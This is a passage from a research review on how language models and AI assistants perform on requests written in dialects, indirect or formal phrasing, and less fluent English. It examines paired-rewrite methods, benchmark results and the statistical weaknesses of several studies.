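A language model can change vocabulary and spelling along with grammar, and it costs little to run. *EnDive* (2025), a set of tests in five dialects, gave GPT-4o three example sentences from eWAVE for each dialect and asked it to rewrite questions in that dialect. Three sentences can't show how often or when speakers use a feature, so the model has to rely on its training for that.

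Models may learn little about African American English (AAE) from their training text, and what they learn may be distorted. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 collections of training text and found that AAE made up as little as 0.007% of the documents. It also found that more than a quarter of the AAE texts in C4, one of these collections, may be inappropriate for a model to generate and may reinforce harmful stereotypes.

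Models can also change the content of a request. Oh and colleagues describe Trans-EnV, a tool in which a language model applies eWAVE's features using guidelines written by a model. One guideline's example was meant to show a change of tense, but it also dropped the time, turning "She visited the museum yesterday" into "She has visited the museum." The rewriting model followed the example and deleted expressions of time, so "It rained on Monday" became "It has rained." A calendar request that lost its day this way would no longer have the same correct outcome as the original.

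Critics often say that models exaggerate dialects, and some evidence supports them. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black American annotators tended to disagree that a set of human-written tweets sounded like something a Black American would say, but agreed that models' continuations of tweets did. The models may have used more of the features that people most readily associate with AAE.

Counts of individual features give a more mixed picture. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, asked three models to write tweets in AAE and to play African Americans telling their life stories in an interview. They compared the output with real interviews and with tweets that probably contained AAE. Some of their results, in uses per 10,000 sentences, were:

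| | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" in interviews | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| Multiple negation in interviews | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| "Ain't" in tweets | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Habitual "be" in tweets | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |

Llama used "ain't" in tweets more than three times as often as people did, while GPT-4o mini almost never used it in interviews. Across the seven features that Dunlap and McCoy counted, the models underused features more often than they overused them. They also rarely used a feature with the same grammatical subjects as people did. The life stories the models wrote contained stereotypes, such as absent fathers, gangs and basketball as an escape. Stereotypes should matter less in rewriting, because the original request fixes the content.

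The figures for "ain't" are the most reliable, because a program can find that word without analysing the sentence. Dunlap and McCoy's detector for habitual "be" was 99% accurate on a hand-labelled sample. However, habitual "be" occurred only about 30 times in 10,000 interview sentences, so a detector that never found it would be right 99.7% of the time.

Other evidence also points to underuse. When De Timmerman and colleagues had models continue conversations in AAE, all of them used less AAE than the human speakers. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on was the best at recognising the dialect's features but used them least. Oh and colleagues found that even strong models slip back into standard grammar when told to write in another dialect, so they had the models apply one grammatical rule at a time. A model-written rewrite may therefore overuse one conspicuous feature and underuse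 most others, which could make a gap look larger or smaller than it is.

Rewarding a model for using more dialect features doesn't necessarily make its writing more dialectal. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained models to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English, using a reward that rose with the number of dialect features a classifier detected. One training method optimised this reward more aggressively than the others. People assessed the output of one model. They did not judge the text produced by this method to be the most dialectal, and a separate linguistic analysis found that it contained the fewest recognisable dialect markers.

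### Checking rewrites against the list that produced them

A feature count is especially misleading when the same list of features was used to generate the text. Han (2026) demonstrated this with Korean dialects in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*. Collections of real dialect conversations exist, but their licence forbids redistribution, so Han asked how well dialect text generated by rules could replace them as training data.

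Han's measure, recovery, is the improvement from synthetic data as a percentage of the improvement from real data. If training on real data raises a score from 20 to 60, and training on synthetic data raises it from 20 to 50, recovery is 75%. One of the scores, "dialectness", counts known regional markers in a model's output. Han found that the rewriting rules could produce every marker on the scoring list, so a model trained on the rules' output was trained to produce exactly what the score counts.

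To measure the effect, Han withheld 20% of the marker types from the rules and scored models only on the withheld markers. A model trained on text from the full rules recovered 91.8% of the gain in dialectness, while one trained on the same amount of text from the reduced rules recovered 8.1%. Recovery rose by two or three points on each of three measures that did not use the marker list: how well the model translated dialect into standard Korean, how often it identified the region, and how closely its own dialect matched sentences that people had written. These rises are no larger than the difference between two runs of the same training recipe. The main comparison used one training run per condition, and no people rated the output.

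The drop to 8.1% can't be applied to tests of understanding, because Han did not measure whether chatbots understand rewritten requests or whether such rewrites inflate the gap between groups. These tests still need an independent check of the rewrites. Counting AAE features in Multi-VALUE's output confirms that the program inserted them, but is not evidence that speakers write that way.

The same caution applies when a developer trains a model on Multi-VALUE's rewrites and then tests it on more of them. The model could show no gap on the test but still misread people who use other words and constructions. Han's results are a reason to check for this, but they don't establish that it happens, since comprehension was one of the measures that held up when the rules had a fifth fewer markers.

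### What synthetic pairs can show

Rule-based programs are better than human rewriters for some purposes. A program can make one known change to thousands of requests and leave everything else alone, so a researcher who finds a difference knows which change caused it. A program can also adapt an existing test to dozens of dialects, and researchers can reuse the test's answers if the rewrites keep the meaning. Paying speakers to adapt tests is effective but, according to Oh and colleagues, prohibitively expensive at scale.

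Such a test measures how sensitive a system is to a kind of text. Estimating the effect on a group also requires knowing how often its members write that way to a chatbot. For example, if dropping "is" lowers the rate at which a system understands requests by 20 percentage points, and 10% of a group's requests drop it, this feature adds 2 percentage points to the group's understanding gap. It adds less if people switch to standard English when they type to a machine. Habits that the rewriting rules omit, such as idioms and abbreviations, may add to the gap.

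Synthetic pairs are therefore good for finding faults, but they give poor estimates of how many people those faults affect. Ziems and colleagues say that good results on their rewrites do not make a model ready for the real world, and they urge developers to test products heavily on material from the intended use.

### Checks a rewrite should pass

The most important check is whether the rewrite keeps the writer's intent. A speaker of the dialect can read the rewrite and say what the writer wants, without seeing the original, because the original would give away the intended meaning. Software can compare names, numbers and dates, but it may mishandle features such as multiple negation. "He don't take no breaks" means that he takes none, but a program that counted negatives might flag it as an error or interpret it as the opposite.

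Speakers should also judge whether anyone would type the sentence to a chatbot, since a grammatical sentence can still be one nobody would write. Comparing tools with each other doesn't answer this question. Native speakers preferred Oh and colleagues' rewrites to Trans-EnV's about 99% of the time, but they were instructed to choose the less bad version if both were bad.

Each dialect needs more than one reviewer, because dialects vary by region, age and background, and a rewrite that one speaker rejects may be normal to another. For Nigerian English, Oh and colleagues recruited Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa annotators. They asked all annotators, whatever their dialect, to judge general usage in their country rather than their own habits. In the five dialects with three annotators each, all three agreed 82% of the time on whether a feature was present.

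Researchers should then compare the length, punctuation, typos, formality and swearing in the two sets of requests. This check would have exposed the problems with the paired tweets. They should also compare how often dialect features appear in the rewritten requests and in text from real speakers, preferably typed requests.

Evaluators also need to report how many rewrites they discarded. Ziems and colleagues started with 6,825 questions rewritten in Indian English and kept 5,289 after speakers corrected or removed the faulty ones, a loss of 23%. If the requests that change most are the most likely to fail review, the remaining ones may make the dialect look easier for the model than it is. Evaluators who discard a rewrite also have to discard its original, so that both scores cover the same requests.

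## Comparing matched pairs: a study of email assistants

A matched pair yields two outcomes for one request, one for the original wording and one for the rewrite. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the paired gap is the average difference over n requests:

paired gap = (1/n) × Σ [outcome(rewritten) − outcome(original)]

Suppose an assistant completes 90 of 100 original requests and 84 of the rewritten ones, a paired gap of −6 percentage points. This average doesn't show changes that cancel out. The rewriting may have made six requests fail, or made ten fail and four others succeed.

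Statisticians call this quantity an average treatment effect, with the rewriting as the treatment. It measures the effect of wording alone only if the request's intent, details and correct outcome stay fixed, along with the model, tools, stored data and scoring rule. The effect can be attributed to one feature, such as dialect, only if the rewrite also leaves length, spelling and other features unchanged.

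Language models often break that last condition. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied reward models, which score the quality of a text. They had GPT-4o rewrite film reviews to change whether they started with a vowel, but it also corrected typos. One misspelled review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it seem that an opening vowel lowered the score. To fix this, they had GPT-4o reverse its own rewrite, then compared the two rewritten texts. Both were now spelled correctly and scored −5.6, so the false effect disappeared. This method works if the rewriter makes the same unintended changes in both directions.

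### Three benchmarks and fourteen rewrites

In *Lost in the Request*, Chen and colleagues measured paired gaps on three benchmarks, or sets of test tasks with a scoring rule.

The first is EnronQA (Ryan, 2025), a set of 528,304 questions and answers about emails in 150 inboxes. Chen and colleagues used 400 of the questions. For each, a search program picks five emails from the user's inbox, and the model answers from them in one sentence.

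The other two benchmarks test agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. *ToolTalk* (Farn and Shin, 2023) contains conversations in which a user asks for help with tasks such as managing email, calendars and alarms. Chen and colleagues used the 50 harder conversations. An agent succeeds in a conversation only if it makes every required call and takes no incorrect action. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office, with tasks such as "Delete my last email from chenwei". Chen and colleagues used its 90 email tasks, and an agent succeeds if it leaves the office's databases in exactly the right state. A one-point difference on one benchmark is not equivalent to a one-point difference on another.

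A language model, gpt-5.4-mini, rewrote each request in ten styles, arranged as five pairs: direct and indirect, concise and verbose, calm and emotionally charged, grammatical and non-grammatical, and formal and casual. In each of the first four pairs, the first style is a plain rewrite that serves as a control. The formal and casual pair has no control because neither style is neutral.

*Making Task-Oriented Dialogue Datasets More Natural by Synthetically Generating Indirect User Requests* (Mannekote, Nam and colleagues, 2024) gives "It's cold in here" as an example of an indirect way to ask someone to raise the temperature.

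For dialect, Chen and colleagues ran the rule-based program Multi-VALUE at full density to produce Indian, Colloquial Singapore, Black South African and Nigerian English. They didn't test African American English.

Each rewrite had to pass up to four checks. Software confirmed that it kept every number and protected detail. A second model, gpt-5.4, judged whether it kept the original intent and had the intended style. For dialect, the style check instead required at least two documented features of that dialect. For four of the styles, a model also had to judge that a person might really have typed the message.

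### What each rewrite cost

The main model, gpt-5.6-terra, had these paired gaps, in percentage points:

| | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Success on original requests* | *92.8%* | *52.7%* | *90.7%* |
| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Verbose | −3.0* | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Emotionally charged | +0.5 | −8.7 | −8.5* |
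| Non-grammatical | −1.8 | −9.3* | −4.1 |
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant result (p < 0.05), with no correction for the number of comparisons. Indirect phrasing and Singapore English had significant losses on all three benchmarks. The figures for the agents are imprecise because the tests are small; for example, the 95% interval for indirect phrasing on ToolTalk runs from −35.4 to −10.9.

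ToolTalk's scoring also magnifies losses, because a conversation has several turns and fails if the agent misses a required call in any of them. Under indirect phrasing, the share of required calls that the agent made fell by 11.3 points, about half the drop in the success rate.

### Control rewrites as a noise floor

Rewording a request can change the outcome even when the new wording has no marked style. The four control rewrites estimate how large such changes are:

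| | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | +0.3 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| Concise | 0.0 | −9.0* | +4.1 |
| Calm | −0.5 | +1.3 | −1.9 |
| Grammatical | 0.0 | −4.8 | −2.6 |

On EnronQA the controls stayed within half a point of zero, so a loss of three points stands out. On ToolTalk, the concise rewrite, a control meant to be harmless, lowered the score by 9.0 points. Losses were clearly larger for indirect phrasing, formal phrasing and Indian English, but about the same for non-grammatical requests (9.3) and Singapore English (8.7). Chen and colleagues argue that shortening an already terse instruction is not a neutral change. That is plausible, but it leaves ToolTalk with three usable controls, the worst of which still lowered the score by 4.8 points.

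The controls also make it possible to compare two texts by the same rewriter, much as Reber and colleagues recommend. Indirect phrasing lowered scores by about 3.5 points on EnronQA, 20 on ToolTalk and 8 on WorkBench when compared with the direct rewrite instead of the original. The effect therefore doesn't come merely from having a model reword the request.

A better control would change as much of the text as the rewrite under test. *Compared to What?* (2026) likens a paraphrase to a placebo and has a model paraphrase about as much of the prompt as the tested change alters. It also runs the unchanged prompt repeatedly to measure how much the output varies by chance. Chen and colleagues ran each agent condition three times and averaged the results, but they didn't match their controls for the amount of change. The dialect rewrites lack a matching control because a rule-based program wrote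 them, while a language model wrote the controls. A suitable control for them would make the same number of harmless grammatical changes while staying in standard English.

### Wrong email or wrong reading

To separate failed searches from misread questions, Chen and colleagues recorded whether the email containing the answer was among the five retrieved.

How much accuracy fell on verbose requests depended on the search program. BM25 matches words, and padding interfered with its search. It found the right email 28 points less often, and accuracy fell by 26 points. With SPLADE, which learns how much weight to give each word and was used for the main results, retrieval hardly changed and accuracy fell by 3.0 points. A developer using BM25 could therefore remove most of the loss by switching to SPLADE.

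Indirect phrasing made both retrieval and answering worse. With SPLADE as the retriever, the main model gave 13 fewer correct answers out of 400, and the search missed the right email for 7 more questions. If each of those 7 misses caused a wrong answer, retrieval explains about half the loss. For the four dialects together, accuracy fell by 3.0 points and retrieval by only 0.9, so most of that loss occurred after the search.

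An earlier study, *Out of Style* (Cao, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025), attributed more of the problem to retrieval. It reworded general-knowledge questions and tested models with and without a search step. On one question set, rewording lowered accuracy by 22.5% with search and 10.8% without it, relative to the original questions. *Out of Style* used different search programs from the email study and did not test dialects or indirect requests. The two studies don't conflict, because the source of the errors depends on the system and the kind of rewording.

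Finding the right email and still answering wrongly doesn't prove that the model misread the question. Chen and colleagues had another model, claude-opus-5, classify the main model's errors of this kind, and one author reviewed every label and changed 23 of 118. In 44 cases, the original wording had produced a correct answer and the rewrite a wrong one:

| Error after a rewrite | Cases |
|---|---|
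| Unsupported content, such as a wrong value or a fact about the wrong person | 19 |
| Incomplete answer | 6 |
| Answer taken from another email | 4 |
| Wrong kind of answer, such as a name instead of a time | 4 |
| False claim that the email lacks the answer | 2 |
| Faulty reference answer or overly strict grading | 9 |

Chen and colleagues count the six cases in the fourth and fifth rows as misreadings of the request. Neither type of error occurred among the 74 cases that no rewrite had caused, which suggests that the rewording produced some real misunderstandings. Six is probably an undercount, since a model that misreads who a question is about may also supply a fact about the wrong person. But nine of the 44 weren't the model's errors. The labels cover only the styles, so they can't show whether the model misread the dialects.

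Rewriting questions in the six marked styles caused more errors on harder questions. Of the questions the model had originally answered correctly, it got 1.6% of the simple ones wrong after the rewrite, but over 4% of those that needed three reasoning steps or asked for two things. A test made up of simple questions would therefore understate the problem.

### Tasks left undone

Agents can fail by taking incorrect actions or by leaving out required ones. The clear effect on ToolTalk was omission, as the share of required calls made fell by 11.3 points under indirect phrasing and 10.3 under formal phrasing. The rate of incorrect actions rose by 3.0 points under indirect phrasing and fell by 1.9 under formal phrasing. Neither change in incorrect actions was statistically significant, but the test is too small to rule out a modest rise.

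WorkBench gives the same picture. Its definition of an unwanted change covers any change that doesn't match the correct outcome, so an agent that fails without making one has changed nothing. Subtracting one rate from the other gives the share of tasks that the agent wrongly left untouched:

| Share of tasks | Original | Indirect | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 9.3% | 20.0% | 21.5% |
| Made an unwanted change | 8.9% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
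| Failed and changed nothing | 0.4% | 13.7% | 16.7% |
| Made no tool call | 0.4% | 1.5% | 12.2% |

The agent often didn't start on formally phrased requests. On indirect ones, it usually made some calls, probably searches, and then stopped. Chen and colleagues conclude that these calls led to the wrong state, citing a lower match between them and the expected calls. That match is a poor guide to success here, because an agent can reach the right result by an unexpected route. Casual phrasing lowered the match even further but reduced accuracy by only 0.4 points.

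An assistant can understand a request and still omit the action. In ToolTalk, a turn ends as soon as the assistant replies to the user, so an assistant that asks "Shall I send it?" gets the same score as one that ignores the request. Someone who only hints that an email should go out might welcome the question. Telling caution from misunderstanding would require reading the assistants' replies, but Chen and colleagues report only counts of calls and outcomes.

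The formal result has another weakness. The published rewriting instructions describe every input as a question about an email and suggest formal openings such as "Could you please confirm" and "I wanted to check". If Chen and colleagues used the same instructions for WorkBench's commands, some rewrites may have asked whether an email had been deleted instead of asking the agent to delete it. The published intent check wouldn't necessarily catch this, since it tests whether two versions request the same information and doesn't mention actions.

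Chen and colleagues suggest that requests fail when the wording hides the main instruction. In "Delete my last email", the main verb names the task. Indirect rewrites often drop that verb, and formal ones tend to move it into a subordinate clause, as in "I would be grateful if you could delete my last email". This can't be the whole explanation, because verbose and formal rewrites on WorkBench kept the original verb as the main verb about equally often (14.4% and 15.5%), yet performance fell by 1.9 points with verbose phrasing and 12.2 points with formal phrasing.

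### Why the best model was not the most even

The main model did best on the original requests, but it also had the most significant losses. Chen and colleagues compared three models on EnronQA and ToolTalk:

| | gpt-5.6-terra | gpt-5.4-mini | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests, EnronQA | 92.8% | 91.2% | 90.2% |
| Original requests, ToolTalk | 52.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |
| Indirect phrasing, ToolTalk | −22.4 | −19.7 | −14.3 |
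| Significant style losses, of 12 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Significant dialect losses, of 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

A baseline score measures performance on one wording, and a model can improve on that wording without improving on others. The pattern is also partly arithmetic, because a model can lose only tasks it was completing. With indirect phrasing, gpt-5.6-terra lost about 43% of its successes on ToolTalk, gpt-5.4-mini about 53% and Kimi about 36%, so gpt-5.4-mini was the least consistent across phrasings by that measure. gpt-5.6-terra still completed about 30% of the indirectly phrased conversations, compared with 25% for Kimi and 18% for gpt-5.4-mini. Switching from gpt-5.6-terra to Kimi would therefore have served indirect writers slightly worse, even though Kimi was more consistent.

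The ranking also depends on the search program. With BM25, Kimi had significant accuracy losses in five of the six marked styles, gpt-5.4-mini in two and gpt-5.6-terra in one, the reverse of the order with SPLADE. A developer therefore can't assume that a model with a higher score will perform more evenly across styles. The result doesn't show that better models are less fair, because evenness here is a property of the whole system. Similarly, Cao and colleagues found that larger models handled informal and hard-to-read questions better than smaller models did, but not questions garbled by translation into Afrikaans and back.

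### How many bad rewrites would explain the gaps

If every rewrite that loses the intent counts as a failure, these bad rewrites contribute a gap of about

−(share of bad rewrites) × (success rate on the originals)

On EnronQA, where the success rate was 92.8%, the whole loss under indirect phrasing would be explained if 3.5% of the rewrites were bad. That share is plausible, because when Cao and colleagues had people examine 250 reworded questions that had passed an automatic similarity check, about 5% no longer had the same answer.

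Chen and colleagues' human check was too small to rule this out. Two authors labelled 120 rewrites, 20 in each of the six marked styles, and agreed with each other about intent every time. Their agreement doesn't show how often the model judge was right. Also, if 3.5% of rewrites were bad, a sample of 20 would contain no bad ones about half the time.

Bad rewrites are a much harder way to explain the ToolTalk result for indirect phrasing, because about 43% of the conversations would need at least one badly rewritten turn. All three models also had significant losses. This is the study's strongest evidence that wording alone changes how much of a task an agent completes.

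WorkBench's figure for indirect phrasing is less reliable. Of the 90 indirect rewrites, 26 failed the checks, mostly because hiding the instruction also hid which email the user meant. The detailed results still list 90 tasks for indirect phrasing. If the rejected rewrites were included, they could account for the entire 10.7-point loss, which is fewer than ten tasks. If the original wording was used in their place, the true effect is larger than 10.7 points.

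Some of WorkBench's tasks also had errors in their prompts or answer keys, as *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports. In one email task, an agent couldn't have worked out the required subject line from the prompt. Correcting the benchmark raised GPT-4's score from 49% to 57%. Chen and colleagues cite the 2024 version, which predates these corrections. A task that no agent can pass in either wording adds a difference of zero to the average, so such faults make the gap between the two wordings look smaller.

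The dialect results are the least secure. The human check covered no dialect rewrites, and if about 3% to 4% of the rewrites on EnronQA were bad, that would explain all four losses. This is a serious possibility because speakers judged about a third of Multi-VALUE's questions inaccurate for Indian English, the variety with the largest losses on EnronQA and ToolTalk. A model judge may have rejected the worst rewrites, but a judge that misreads a dialect could also reject sound rewrites that the tested model would misread, hiding a real gap.

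Full density adds to the uncertainty, and Chen and colleagues call it a deliberate worst case. The losses show that heavily altered text can lower an assistant's accuracy even when it finds the right email, but they don't show how many speakers the problem affects. On EnronQA, about 60 dialect rewrites turned a correct answer into a wrong one. That is few enough for speakers of each variety to read them all and say whether the question was still clear.

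## What paired tests of dialect and fluency have found

The email study generated its dialects by rule and left out AAE. For the ReDial test set, Lin and colleagues paid AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 reasoning problems with known correct answers, taken from seven existing tests of programming, mathematics, logic and planning. In late 2024, thirteen models solved an average of 59.7% of the problems in SAE and 52.9% in AAE, and all thirteen did worse in AAE. GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, and o1, an early reasoning model, from 89.2% to 86.6%. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures don't describe current ones, but the failures are still instructive because only some of them look like misunderstanding.

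In one programming task, the African American English version of the prompt said "you gon' write a python function" and gave the function's name. GPT-4o took this as a general statement and missed the instruction to use that name.

GPT-4o's largest drop, on planning problems, seems to have a different cause. These problems describe the steps of a job, how long each takes and which must come first, and the model has to work out the total time. GPT-4o solved 78.3% of them in SAE and only 31.2% in AAE. When Lin and colleagues told it to think step by step, it solved 76.2% and 66.2%. That instruction should not have helped so much if GPT-4o hadn't understood the AAE problems. Perhaps the SAE wording led it to work through the problems unasked, while the AAE wording led it to answer straight away. In that case, the model would have served AAE speakers worse even though it understood their requests.

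Lin and colleagues also told models to rephrase each problem in standard English before answering. Scores generally rose for both versions, but AAE scores with rephrasing stayed below SAE scores without it. This result is also inconclusive, because a model that misreads a problem will carry the mistake into its rephrasing.

### Three grammar rules and a misleading 20%

Pan and colleagues used Multi-VALUE to rewrite the questions in three multiple-choice tests: BoolQ, a set of science exam questions, and MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects. They left the answer options in Standard American English. With the questions in African American English, GPT-4o mini, the strongest of their three models, scored 1.9 percentage points lower on BoolQ, 0.7 lower on the science questions and 2.3 lower on MMLU.

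These losses are much smaller than the reduction of "up to 20%" in Pan and colleagues' summary, which counts only questions that the model had answered correctly in SAE. They chose this subset because the model had shown that it could answer those questions, but the choice creates a loss even where there is none overall. The most extreme case is Gemma 2B, a very small model, on MMLU in Singapore English. It missed 21.6% of the questions it had answered correctly in SAE, but scored 34.1% on the whole test in both versions because it lost about 850 correct answers and gained about as many.

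Guessing explains how this can happen. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that could reliably answer 12% of them and guessed on the rest would score about 34%, and nearly two thirds of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. Any rewording that changes the guesses, even one into plain SAE, will turn many of those correct answers into wrong ones. Only the net change over all questions can show that the dialect reduced accuracy.

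Pan and colleagues then applied grammar rules one at a time, and picked out three that did much of the damage:

| Rule | Example of a rewritten question | Change in accuracy where the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Existential "it" (for "there") | "is it a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid" | −3.1 points |
| "Y'all" (for "you") | "can y'all drive with a beer in texas" | −1.3 points |
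| Zero copula (no "be" before a noun phrase) | "Alpha emission a type of what?" | −1.0 point |

In AAE, Appalachian English and Southern English, one of these rules alone accounted for 64% to 85% of the loss on the questions it could change. But these shares again count only questions that the model had answered correctly in SAE. The loss attributed to a rule therefore includes answers that the model got right by luck and would have lost under any rewording, so the shares probably overstate how much of the problem a developer could fix by training on three constructions.

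Existential "it" could plausibly cause real misreading, because "is it a difference" can look like a question about something already mentioned. Misreading is a less plausible explanation for errors with "y'all". When asked for the critical value for a 94% confidence interval, GPT-4o mini correctly chose 1.88. When the question began "Y'all gotta construct", it chose 1.96, the value for the more familiar 95% interval. A multiple-choice score can't show whether the model misread the number or understood the question and mistakenly gave a common answer.

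### When a language model writes the dialect

Reported losses are much larger in tests where a language model does the rewriting. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite 2,850 MMLU questions in AAE, following eleven grammar rules. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science and from 80.4% to 68.7% in the humanities. On a separate set of logic puzzles, it fell by only 1.8 points. To check the rewrites, they converted the AAE questions back to SAE and found that 93.7% kept the original meaning. If the other 6.3% did not, that could explain several of the 14 points lost in social science, but not all of them.

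*EnDive* used GPT-4o to rewrite questions from 12 tests into five dialects. It found even larger losses, but they are harder to trust because the early version discarded rewrites that were too close to the original wording, which left the most heavily changed questions. On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-v3 scored 89.5% in SAE and 60.9% in AAE. With step-by-step reasoning, it scored 90.3% and 84.1%, so most of the loss disappeared, as it did for GPT-4o on the planning problems.

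The losses were also suspiciously similar across dialects. On a test that asks which noun a pronoun refers to, DeepSeek-v3's accuracy fell from about 82% to between 54% and 63% in all five dialects, which is close to guessing on a two-way choice. Yet Chicano English differs from SAE far less than Singapore English does, and converting questions into it changed far fewer of them in Pan and colleagues' tests. It is more likely that GPT-4o's rewriting damaged the pronoun questions, which depend on exact wording, than that five different dialects all made them unreadable. Native speakers rated a sample of 120 rewrites at least 6.02 out of 7 on average for faithfulness, but an average doesn't show how many questions became unanswerable.

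On one programming test, DeepSeek-v3 scored higher in AAE (86.5%) than in SAE (74.3%) when told to reason step by step, because the instruction lowered its SAE score by 12 points and left the dialect scores almost unchanged. The gap is unlikely to mean that the model understands AAE better. A quirk in how it formatted its answers, or in how the test scored them, would be a simpler explanation.

### Newer models, and dialect against random noise

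In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested eight newer models on a modified ReDial set of 1,200 multiple-choice problems, with errors corrected and duplicates removed. All eight did worse in AAE, whether or not they reasoned step by step. With step-by-step reasoning, the losses ranged from 1.5 points for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to 5.7 points for a Llama model of the same size. GPT-5.5, the newest closed model tested, fell from 91.1% to 88.0%.

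A gap like this could arise simply because unusual text is harder to process. To test this, Yang randomly swapped, inserted or deleted characters in the SAE problems or scrambled their capitals, and also translated the problems into other languages. AAE lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, while the noise and the translations lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. The comparison with noise used nine open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. GPT-5.5 also lost 3.09 points in AAE, by coincidence, but nobody has shown that AAE lowers its accuracy more than noise does.

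The result fits the earlier finding of Lin and colleagues that larger models do worse on AAE than on typo-filled text that is equally hard to predict. In Yang's data, deleting 15% of the characters roughly doubled the models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly they predict a text. AAE raised perplexity by only 65% but lowered accuracy more, so unfamiliar text can't be the whole explanation.

The comparison supports only limited conclusions, because noise keeps the original phrasing, whereas the AAE speakers rephrased. Noise is therefore no substitute for a paraphrase in standard English. The losses from noise are also surprisingly small compared with those in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), where heavy typing errors in GSM8K problems lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 76.9% to 58.1%.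 The answer options in Yang's version may have helped models recover from damaged text, or the smallest models may have been guessing so often that damage made little difference.

In some languages, dialect and noise have more in common. Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, further trained an older model, Llama 2 7B, on text with random character errors and no deliberately added dialect. They then tested how well a classifier trained on standard German could identify commands in German dialects from the model's internal activity. Accuracy rose from 61.1% to 71.2%, compared with 65.4% after the same amount of training on clean text. The German dialects tested differ from the standard mainly in spelling, so training on misspelled words helps. ReDial's AAE differs more in grammar and phrasing.

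### Why similar embeddings don't prove equal meaning

Yang argues that a difference in meaning does not explain the gap, because a model rates the two versions as nearly equivalent. The evidence comes from an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors x and y agree in direction:

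similarity(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

A value of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Standard American English sentences and their Multi-VALUE rewrites scored above 0.98 in all five dialects tested, higher than any noisy or translated copy. Pairs of unrelated texts scored about 0.41.

These scores show that the pairs share a topic and most of their content, but not that they ask for the same thing. Multi-VALUE does not change the vocabulary, so the shared words should produce high similarity. On tweets that people had rewritten, the similarity between AAE and SAE was 0.92. Copies of the SAE tweets with 5% of their characters replaced at random scored higher, at 0.956, so a higher score does not reliably mean that a rewrite preserves meaning better.

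A small difference in wording can also change the correct answer. If one version of the confidence-interval question asked about 94% and another about 95%, they would be almost identical but have different answers. Losing a single condition can also change the answer to a logic problem. Yang did not report similarity scores for the ReDial problems on which accuracy fell.

The scores also can't show that the tested models understood the problems, because they come from a separate embedding model, which has 300 million parameters and solved none of the problems. Even similar activity inside the model that answers wouldn't guarantee a similar response. In Kwon's experiment with the birdhouse messages, models registered what a person wanted but didn't act on it. Yang also found that a simple classifier could tell from a model's internal activity, with at least 99% accuracy, whether a problem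 had been in AAE or SAE. That isn't evidence of misunderstanding, since a person fluent in both can tell them apart too.

### What the character test rules out

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. The tokenizer may keep "building" whole but cut "buildin'" into three pieces. In the human-rewritten tweets, AAE averaged 0.07 more tokens per word than SAE. Many researchers have suspected that this extra splitting causes the accuracy gap.

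Yang tested whether the uneven splitting of words caused the gap by making nine models read the ReDial problems one character at a time, so that "building" and "buildin'" were both split into single characters. If uneven splitting were the cause, the gap should have closed. It widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall.

The test makes it unlikely that uneven splitting at the time of use is the main cause, so changing how a finished model splits its input probably wouldn't be enough to fix the problem. The tokenizer may still have done harm during training, since all nine models learned from text split in the usual way and retain what they learned about AAE from it. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models with different tokenizers.

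### Fluency and the mirroring of style

Tests of fluency raise the same problem, because a less fluent request may also contain less information. FABLE, the dataset behind Zhou, Lin and Jurgens's study of writing requests, has 190,911 English prompts based on requests people sent to chatbots. A language model varied the fluency by translating Chinese requests into English at four levels of skill in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). At the lowest level, one request begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". A higher-level version has correct grammar and still asks for the same email.

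Zhou, Lin and Jurgens gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models, and another model rated the responses from 1 to 5. Ratings were 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for each one-level improvement in a prompt, depending on the kind of skill, with content and mechanics mattering most. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rise of 0.21 points.

The effect of content probably doesn't reflect fluency. The instructions for the lowest content level asked for ideas that were "vague, off-topic, or insufficient", so some of those prompts may have left out what the user wanted. The judge was given a full and fluent translation of the request, and could mark a response down for missing details that the model never received. People who compared 100 translations with the originals gave them 4.13 out of 5 for preserving meaning, so some meaning may have been lost. The effect of mechanics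 is better evidence about fluency, but a quality score doesn't show that spelling errors made the models misread anything.

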